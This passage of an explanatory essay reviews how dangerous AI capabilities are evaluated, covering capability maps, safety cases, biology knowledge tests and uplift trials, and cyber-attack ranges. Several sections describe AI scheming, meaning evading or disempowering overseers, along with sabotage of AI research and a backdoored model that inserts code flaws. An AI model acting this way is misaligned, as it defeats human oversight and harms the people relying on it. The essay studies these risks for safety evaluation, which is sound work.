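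A single gradient works reasonably well for this example, since many of the later skills seem to require the earlier ones. It works less well for the stolen records, where the thief can use either deceptive messages or flaw-finding, so neither is a "but for" skill. The strict definition would exclude both from the map, leaving only "entry by some means", which is hard to test. If the evaluator put deceptive messages on the gradient anyway, a model that wrote unconvincing messages would seem far from the red line even if it was excellent at finding flaws.

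Pistillo and Stix depart from the strict definition when they say that a thief with locksmithing abilities is "more effective" than one without. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a short summary, returns to the strict definition. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that their illustration is incomplete, and in a footnote they recommend that a fuller version link the skills in a network.

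When capabilities form a network, closeness to the red line needs a new definition. Spera defines it as the smallest number of further capabilities a model would need to complete a given capability. A model that can write deceptive messages and move through computer networks is one capability away from the theft, and so is a model that can find flaws and move through networks. This measure correctly handles alternative routes to the theft, but it counts every missing capability equally, even though one might arrive with the next model and another might take years.

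### Separating a prerequisite from the ability to do harm

Balesni and colleagues also show how a map can support an argument that a model is safe. They divide the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes the outcome, given that it schemes)

They don't expect anyone to fill in reliable numbers and warn that current estimates would very likely be miscalibrated. The formula is still useful because one small factor makes the whole product small, so a developer with strong evidence that one factor is small needs less evidence about the others.

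Capability tests are relevant to the first and last factors. For the first, Balesni and colleagues define a prerequisite they call scheming reasoning. A model has it if, given a goal and a strong incentive, it can realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it through oversight. It must also be able to work out that it should play along for now, evade or disempower the overseers, or change their goals, and then do so. For the last factor, the tests measure whether the model could do serious damage if it tried. They cover familiar abilities such as cyber-offense, and others that matter especially for scheming, such as sabotaging AI research or persuading a powerful person to take an extreme action.

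Scheming reasoning is therefore an enabling capability, and sabotage is a direct one. A low score on either could support a claim of safety, but the two claims would cover different risks. A model without scheming reasoning cannot scheme, however good it is at sabotage, but it could still do harm in other ways. For example, Balesni and colleagues describe a person who secretly trains a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions. Such a model doesn't need to plan, so a test of its scheming reasoning would miss the danger. A developer who relies on a low score for scheming reasoning would need further evidence, such as security measures that prevent tampering with the training data, or tests showing that the model could not do the damage even after such training.

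An inability can also depend on the setting. For example, a very persuasive model can't use that ability if it is used only to sort items into categories and can't write anything else.

### From the map to the tests

With the rules in place, the company example looks like this:

| Capability | What it requires | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the records | Entry AND movement AND extraction | An end-to-end test on a simulated company network |
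| Entry | Deceptive message OR software flaw | The tests of the two routes |
| Deceptive message | Persuasive writing, knowledge of the recipient | Volunteers judge the model's messages alongside genuine ones |
| Software flaw | Reading code, recognising mistakes in it | An unfamiliar program with a planted flaw |
| Movement | Finding a path between machines | A practice network where the model must get from one machine to another |
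| Extraction | Locating records and copying them unnoticed | Dummy records on a monitored machine |

In this table, movement and extraction have no substitute, so a model that lacks either cannot carry out the theft alone. It could still help a thief who has the missing skill.

Goemans and colleagues work through this stage for software flaws, using two suites of hacking exercises, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. The scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison, so they want to measure how a non-expert and an apprentice perform on the same exercises with only an internet search. This comparison is imperfect because volunteers in a study don't have the motives or the practical constraints of real attackers.

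Every task should test a capability on the map. Gekker and colleagues found that evaluators had repeatedly used challenges from CSAW, a long-running student hacking competition, even though some of the challenges test general computer science. In one, the model has to get through a maze using a standard search method. The result counts toward the model's "cyber" score but doesn't show whether the model can carry out any part of an attack.

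Conversely, every capability on the map should have a test. Balesni and colleagues call this requirement task suite completeness. They allow a missing test only when evaluators can be confident that a model that fails the existing tests would also fail the missing one. That confidence is hard to justify because a model's ability or inability to do one task often does not carry over to a related task in any simple way.

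"Software flaw" is one row in the table, but it covers many kinds of mistakes in many programming languages. Gekker and colleagues consider it impractical to build a suite that contains all of them. They recommend varying the type of flaw, the context and the language, so that uneven progress is less likely to surprise evaluators. They leave open how many similar challenges a model must fail before an evaluator can conclude it would fail the rest. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks their model does badly on, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the selection.

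### Starting from capabilities instead of harms

The methods described so far start from a harm that someone has already thought of. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a short proposal from a participant in the MATS research training programme, works from capabilities to risks instead. It proposes listing risks and cognitive capabilities, then checking which of the risks each combination of capabilities might enable. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, because people who start from a risk tend to look for support for what they already believe about it. Starting from a set of abilities lets them think like an attacker who has just acquired those abilities.

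The difficulty is the number of combinations. Published lists of cognitive capabilities typically have 15 to 50 entries, according to the proposal. Each entry is either in a combination or not, so 15 entries give 2¹⁵, or about 33 thousand combinations, and 50 give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At one minute per combination, one person would take about 14 working weeks to review the shorter list. A computer checking a million combinations per second would take 36 years to get through the longer one. Skills also come in degrees. With three levels for each skill, the shorter list gives over 14 million combinations.

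Analysts could reduce the work by starting with single skills and pairs and recording only the smallest dangerous sets, because if a small combination is enough for a harm, every larger combination that contains it is also enough. But somebody still has to judge each remaining combination, and cognitive skills are so general that the judgments may not be informative. Understanding what another person believes and keeping a long plan in mind would help a sales assistant as well as a thief. The proposal also leaves out knowledge, and knowledge of how networks are arranged may be just what the outsider lacks.

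The proposal describes itself as 30 to 60 minutes of work and says the analysis may prove intractable. It also suggests starting with high-priority risks, which is close to the usual order. It is probably most useful as a check after one group of analysts has drawn its map. A second group would then look at small combinations and try to think of harms the map lacks.

| Framework | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
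|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | A decision, a scenario and what the actor can already do | A short list of critical capabilities with danger levels | Does not show how capabilities combine |
| Balesni and colleagues | A threat model | A graph, a task suite and an overall probability | A missing capability or test; arrows without a stated rule |
| Pistillo and Stix | A red line | Necessary skills in order of closeness to it | Harms that have alternative routes |
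| *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* | A list of risks and a list of cognitive capabilities | The risks that each combination might enable | Too many combinations; skills too general |
| Spera | Capabilities and the rules that join them | Everything a given set of capabilities makes possible | Needs the rules in advance; ignores degrees of skill |

### Routes missing from the map

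A developer who uses a map to argue that a model is safe has to show that the model cannot complete any route to the harm, so a single route missing from the map defeats the argument. In the company example, the thief might buy a former employee's password that still works. A model that fails the tests of both messages and flaws could still help him with movement and extraction.

If the map leaves out something the thief needs, such as a way past an alarm, the model will look too dangerous, but if it leaves out another way to carry out the theft, the model will look safer than it really is. Reviewers should therefore look mainly for missing alternatives, especially ways around the capability on which the safety argument depends. For example, if the argument is that the model cannot move through networks, they should ask whether the records are ever on the first machine the thief would reach.

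Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, looked for routes to severe harm that did not need these capabilities.

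Two historical cases count against the stealth requirement. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

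The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two because the reviewers define severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both cases were accidents, and an AI system that meant to cause such an outage might need some skill to make its change look innocent. But it is hard to see why it would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The cases seriously weaken the claim that this level of stealth is necessary, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such an outage.

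The reviewers also describe routes that involve more than one model. A deployed model might weaken a company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model might exploit the weakness. A map of what the first model can do alone would not include this harm.

Balesni and colleagues explicitly assume that the capability set is complete, but say that no agreed procedure can ensure this. They suggest putting substantial resources into threat modelling, involving diverse experts and updating the graph as research advances. Goemans and colleagues offer more specific replies, including testing the easiest scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated skills. If a model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones that nobody has listed. This is reasonable if what is easy for people is also easy for the model, but it might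 not be. For example, a model could write clumsy messages and still find flaws that most people would miss.

For attacks that nobody has foreseen, Goemans and colleagues rely on measures taken after release. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every possible attack only because "novel" includes everything missing from the map. The developer watches for novel attacks, revises the safety case if any appear, and keeps an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The plan also fails for a model whose weights are public, since people can keep using their copies.

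They also recommend outside validation, including cooperation with national security authorities, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument add that outsiders should analyse the pathways themselves and then compare their results with the developer's. Separate analysis makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same route, but it cannot prove that no route has been missed. Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

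End-to-end tests can help too, because they let the model choose its own route. A model that has to steal dummy records from a simulated company may get in by a route that nobody had put on the map. But it can only use routes that the simulation contains, so it will not find a former employee's password if the builders never thought to include one.

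## Biology: knowledge tests, troubleshooting tests and laboratory trials

Evaluators cannot run an end-to-end test for a biological weapon, because even a partial attempt could produce something dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that just collecting the most sensitive information in one dataset would help an attacker. Evaluators therefore rely on proxy tests, which vary in how much of the harmful work they include.

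| Kind of test | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Recalling facts related to hazardous work | Using the facts |
| Troubleshooting questions | Working out why an experiment failed | Doing the experiment |
| Multi-step computer tasks | Combining biology and software | Nearly all physical work |
| Computer-based uplift study | A person doing such tasks with a model's help | Physical work |
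| Laboratory uplift trial | A person doing stand-in laboratory tasks with a model's help | Dangerous materials, and getting a laboratory |
| The harmful act | Making and releasing a pathogen | Nothing, but nobody can responsibly test it |

Knowledge questions measure an enabling capability, while a laboratory trial comes close to measuring the direct capability, which here means giving decisive help to a person making a weapon.

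*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking a proxy before relying on it. Researchers would rate tasks on common scales to see how similar they are, then accept the proxy only if its scores predict scores on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This would weed out bad proxies, but the harmful task itself can never be part of the check, so someone still has to argue that it is similar enough to the tasks that were checked.

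### Knowledge questions

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote threat scenarios, then turned them into questions an attacker might face while carrying them out. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

To keep dangerous information out of their questions, Li and colleagues asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. Published research on enhancing pathogens, for example, is a precursor to creating new ones. In chemistry, they asked about neighbours, which are topics close to the boundary of what is sensitive. A component is one part of a hazardous whole, such as one piece of a cyberweapon.

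A wrong answer about a necessary component is stronger evidence of inability than a wrong answer about a neighbouring topic. The overall score mixes all three kinds of question, so it is hard to interpret precisely.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They do not treat a high score as proof that a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

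They also tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones. While writing the set, they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and used these as a private test for two open models. They then applied "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and tested the models again. On the public biology questions, the smaller model fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the larger from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Each model scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

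This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation. General capability changed much less, with the smaller model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge falling only from 58.5% to 57.0%, so it can't alone explain why the public and private scores fell together. However, both sets consist of questions about hazardous biology. Li and colleagues claim to show that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but the experiment shows only that such models have less knowledge of the most sensitive topics in biology.

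WMDP soon became too easy for leading models. By June 2025 they had largely saturated it, with scores near the maximum, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz.

### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is harder. The non-profit SecureBio developed it to measure how well a model can help troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. Many of its 322 questions include images, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice. The designers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP.

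Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or language models. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest result as of June 2025, and outperformed 94% of the experts.

The experts' average looks surprisingly low, probably in part because of the scoring. Each question has between four and ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she gets a seven-statement question right 0.8⁷ of the time, or about 21%. A model that judges each statement correctly 89% of the time would score about 44%, so a model can double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

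Scores have continued to rise. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026, about the same as teams of top virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. These results come from outside testers. Developers' own documents can be harder to interpret. In its documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic called the VCT saturated because the score exceeded the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model was still far from a perfect score.

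Refusals make models harder to compare. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two related biology tests, but did better than a newer model on the questions they answered. Evaluators who count refusals as wrong answers measure safeguards along with capability, while those who leave refusals out compare models on different questions. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids both problems, and SecureBio had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

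### From answering questions to doing tasks

A model that can explain why an experiment failed might still be unable to plan and complete one. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests this with multi-step tasks that require both biology and software skills. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This weakens the objection that models only know facts, but the model was using a working robot that somebody else had set up.

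None of these tests involves a person who needs help, so they cannot measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people without the model always fail and some people with it succeed, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has made a new kind of actor dangerous. A second ratio compares people using the model with either people alone or the model alone, whichever does better. A value below 1 means the combination does worse than the better of the two.

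Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used all three conditions for work done entirely on a computer. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those in the treatment group could use several leading models from 2025. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the VCT, they scored about 28%.

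The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some participants evidently failed to get a model's best answer, or got it and changed it. Safeguards were probably not the main obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining the relevant information.

Several features of the study limit what the large ratio shows. Only ten people took the written tests, though each answered many questions, and another 47 did the coding tasks. Everyone knew whether they had a model. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. Most importantly, models were already good at these tests, so participants could do well simply by submitting the model's answer, whereas laboratory work requires someone to act on the answer.

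### The laboratory trial

In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the first large laboratory trial recalls that they ran it because models had begun to outperform experts on biology tests, but nobody knew whether novices could use a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants in the model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

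The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a stand-in virus and measure genetic material. They received only a general objective for each task and no human guidance. They had to find out how to do each task and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

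Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, or main outcome, as completing all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

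Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. The model estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower success rate, although the estimated probability of a benefit was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the primary endpoint because they chose it after seeing how few participants had finished, but it is a reasonable way to use data that a pass/fail count ignores.

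### Why high scores and a null result can both be true

Both uplift studies used systems from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain why uplift was large on the computer and small or absent in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

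One explanation is that some laboratory work depends on tacit skills, such as keeping steady hands and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because it let them watch someone do the work.

But tacit skill doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded in the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on this kind of skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The cell task result partly supports this view, though far fewer people completed the whole sequence.

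The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. In that task, participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do on a computer alone. Hong and colleagues had credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

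If all 56 people were ready to do the physical work, only 21% of them succeeded at it, and lack of practical skill looks like the main problem. If only the 29 who chose the right materials were ready, 41% succeeded, and lack of skill appears to explain less of the failure. The other 27 might not have done as well with the right materials, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, much of the failure occurred before the work required any tacit skill.

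How novices used the models also mattered. Experts write VCT questions in technical language and include the information needed for an answer. A novice, by contrast, has to work out what to ask, describe the problem properly and notice when the answer is wrong. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have shown what had gone wrong. Heavy users of the models were no more likely than lighter users to succeed in the cell task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer models do.

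Finally, too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts of 12% and 27% were also too high. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

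### What the trial cannot exclude

The trial's confidence interval is compatible with a model doubling the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, so the result is too often described as showing no uplift. The interval does rule out a fivefold increase, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might need to detect. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, fairly says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

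That confidence applies only to novices using those models over eight weeks. A person with some training might benefit more, because they could recognise bad advice and ask better questions. A determined attacker might also spend longer on the work than a paid volunteer, but would have to find a fully equipped laboratory, which the trial provided. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to join them into one continuous project, so the trial did not test even the harmless version of the work from start to finish.

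There can be danger even when a language model provides no uplift. Nine people with little experience completed all three core tasks, five of them without a language model.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no laboratory uplift trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, especially for the steps done on a computer. But better advice would help only participants who could carry it out, and reviewing old conversations cannot show how many could.

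### Deciding when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers have had to choose protections without knowing clearly whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons, a level of risk it calls ASL-3. Anthropic did not claim that the model had this ability, but applied the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

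Ho and Berg examined whether the tests behind such decisions measured the risk. They reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological evaluations and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published no results.

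Many of the remaining tests were too poorly described to interpret. In one study, Anthropic set a danger level of five times the performance of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or the level was impossible to reach, and readers cannot tell which from the published description. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed scoring guide could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would reveal little.

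Ho and Berg also found that the tests did not answer the strongest sceptics' argument that most people are stopped by a lack of physical skill and laboratory access. They thought laboratory trials were probably necessary to settle the question of physical skill. They warned that such trials could overestimate uplift if the tasks were too simple or the laboratory came ready-made, and underestimate it if participants had too little time. Hong and colleagues' trial that summer had both a ready-made laboratory and a short deadline.

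Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions anyway. These conclusions are consistent. High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous, but they mean its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the relevant abilities. Developers continue to take such precautions. For example, OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

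The null result from the laboratory does not restore the argument from inability for current models, because the trial tested models that developers have since replaced. A new trial takes months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores between trials. While the evidence is this uncertain, it is sensible for developers to add safeguards when they cannot rule out danger, because mistakenly treating a model as safe could be far worse than guarding it unnecessarily. But this policy depends on developers looking for the danger. A developer that runs no biological tests cannot rule it out either, but has no worrying result that would prompt it to act.

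## Computer attacks and self-replication: separate skills and complete chains

Evaluators can build a simulated company network and let a model attempt a complete attack on it, which harms nobody as long as the simulation stays isolated. They can also test the same model on separate hacking skills and compare the results. No similar comparison is possible for biological weapons, so computer attacks offer a much better check on whether scores on separate skills predict success at a complete attack.

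### Separate exercises

Most tests of separate hacking skills are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test-taker has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level exercises from four competitions. The model gets a goal, some files and a computer on which it can run commands, and a program checks whether it has found the flag.

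Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each exercise by how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without help, none solved an exercise that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at exercises that teams had solved faster than that succeeded. The software that ran the models may have contributed to the failures on longer exercises, because it kept only the original instructions and the last three responses and results in memory.

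Each exercise is also divided into subtasks, which are questions that lead step by step to the flag. In one published example, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. It failed to identify the file that contained a flaw, but the next question named that file. Subtask scores therefore measure how well a model can carry out steps that someone else has already worked out. They are useful for judging how much the model could help an expert who already has a plan, but much less useful for judging what it could do alone.

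Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which called Cybench a precursor, also complained that existing benchmarks covered only some of the risks, and not always at a relevant level of difficulty. It wanted tests of the entire attack, with scores that evaluators could compare to the abilities of specific kinds of attacker. To score highly, a model should have to identify the subtasks, work out how they relate and link them without supervision.

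Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a capture-the-flag exercise typically demonstrates one skill, while a real attack may combine many discoveries. They still consider carefully chosen exercises effective proxies for real hacking. This was a reasonable view in 2024, because a model that couldn't solve a 12-minute exercise was unlikely to carry out a major attack alone. But solving all 40 exercises would not have shown that a model could carry out such an attack.

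The 2024 scores can't be used to judge current models. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Introducing SOLVE+* that many benchmarks for specific cyber tasks are starting to saturate. Harder exercises can still distinguish between the leading models. In the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

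### Finding the expensive stages of an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, start with the complete attack and work back to the skills worth testing. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a standard seven-stage model of an attack. The first stage is reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, and the last is carrying out the attacker's goal.

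They argue that AI's main danger in this area is that it could make laborious stages of an attack easy. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, which limits some attacks to well-funded groups. How much a model helps therefore depends on which stage it makes easier. If finding a flaw takes 80% of an attacker's total effort, halving that work saves 40% of the total, while completely automating a stage that takes 5% saves only 5%.

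The framework has four steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, according to how common and severe they were and how much AI might help.
2. Look for bottlenecks in each type. They used detailed timelines of real attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They describe such estimates as subjective and dependent on context.
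3. Select tests for the skills needed at those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and estimate how far the model would reduce the attacker's costs.

They compare the first step to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The basket has to change as attackers change their methods, or evaluators will measure the cost of attacks that nobody carries out any more.

The tests by Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 private exercises that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.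 It often made small mistakes in commands, relied on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach.

The high score for avoiding detection is interesting because few earlier evaluations had tested that skill. However, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these exercises may have been easier for the model because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. The differences between skills may also rest on very few successes. One success in 16 would give the lowest rate, and one in nine the next lowest.

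A bigger problem is that the tests measured success rates, while the argument is about how much work a model saves an attacker. A model that passes 40% of exercises in avoiding detection does not necessarily save 40% of the work, since the attacker has to check its output and a single mistake might reveal the attack. The model could run only 30 commands per exercise, so the results may understate what it could do with a higher limit. The framework is most useful for deciding which skills to test, but it does not show whether a model that has those skills can combine them.

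### A complete attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found isolated exercises too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, so it began building tests of complete attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that isolated exercises also represent defensive monitoring poorly.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes.

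Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten attempts and averaged about 22 steps.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI points out that a model can improve substantially between versions, without the release of a new model. But ten attempts are too few to measure how much Mythos Preview improved. If its two versions had been equally good, chance alone would more than a third of the time produce a difference at least as large as the one between three and six successes.

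The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. This result is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

The earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower illustrates a weakness of end-to-end tests. AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. To test that skill, evaluators would have needed a separate test or a version of the range in which the model started further along.

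### What partial progress predicted

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, which was a useful warning because a model that can link that many steps may not be far from finishing. But this did not mean the model was halfway there, since the remaining steps could have been much harder than the first 16, or one difficult step could have been the only obstacle.

Averages can also hide how a model improved. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three attempts that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the improvement came from the three that finished. Evaluators should publish the result of each attempt and where it stopped, because two models with the same average can have very different chances of completing an attack.

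Scores on separate exercises predicted completion only if the exercises were hard enough. On AISI's easier exercises, Mythos Preview was in the same top group as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Yet only Mythos Preview could finish the range. The expert-level exercises distinguished the models better, as a comparison in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* shows:

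| Model | Expert-level separate exercises | Complete attacks on The Last Ones at that time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None reported |

The two models that finished the range had clearly higher scores on the exercises. This suggests that hard exercises can help identify models that are close to completing an attack, though four models are too few to establish a threshold. Of the two, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the exercises but finished the range slightly less often, a difference that means little with so few attempts.

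Models with near-perfect scores on long exercises did not always complete a full attack. AISI has six separate exercises that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, although both had only a fortieth of the token budget available on the range. In the same report, Mythos Preview failed to finish that range, The Last Ones, in four of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 failed in seven of ten. Completing an attack evidently requires something that the exercises do not measure well.

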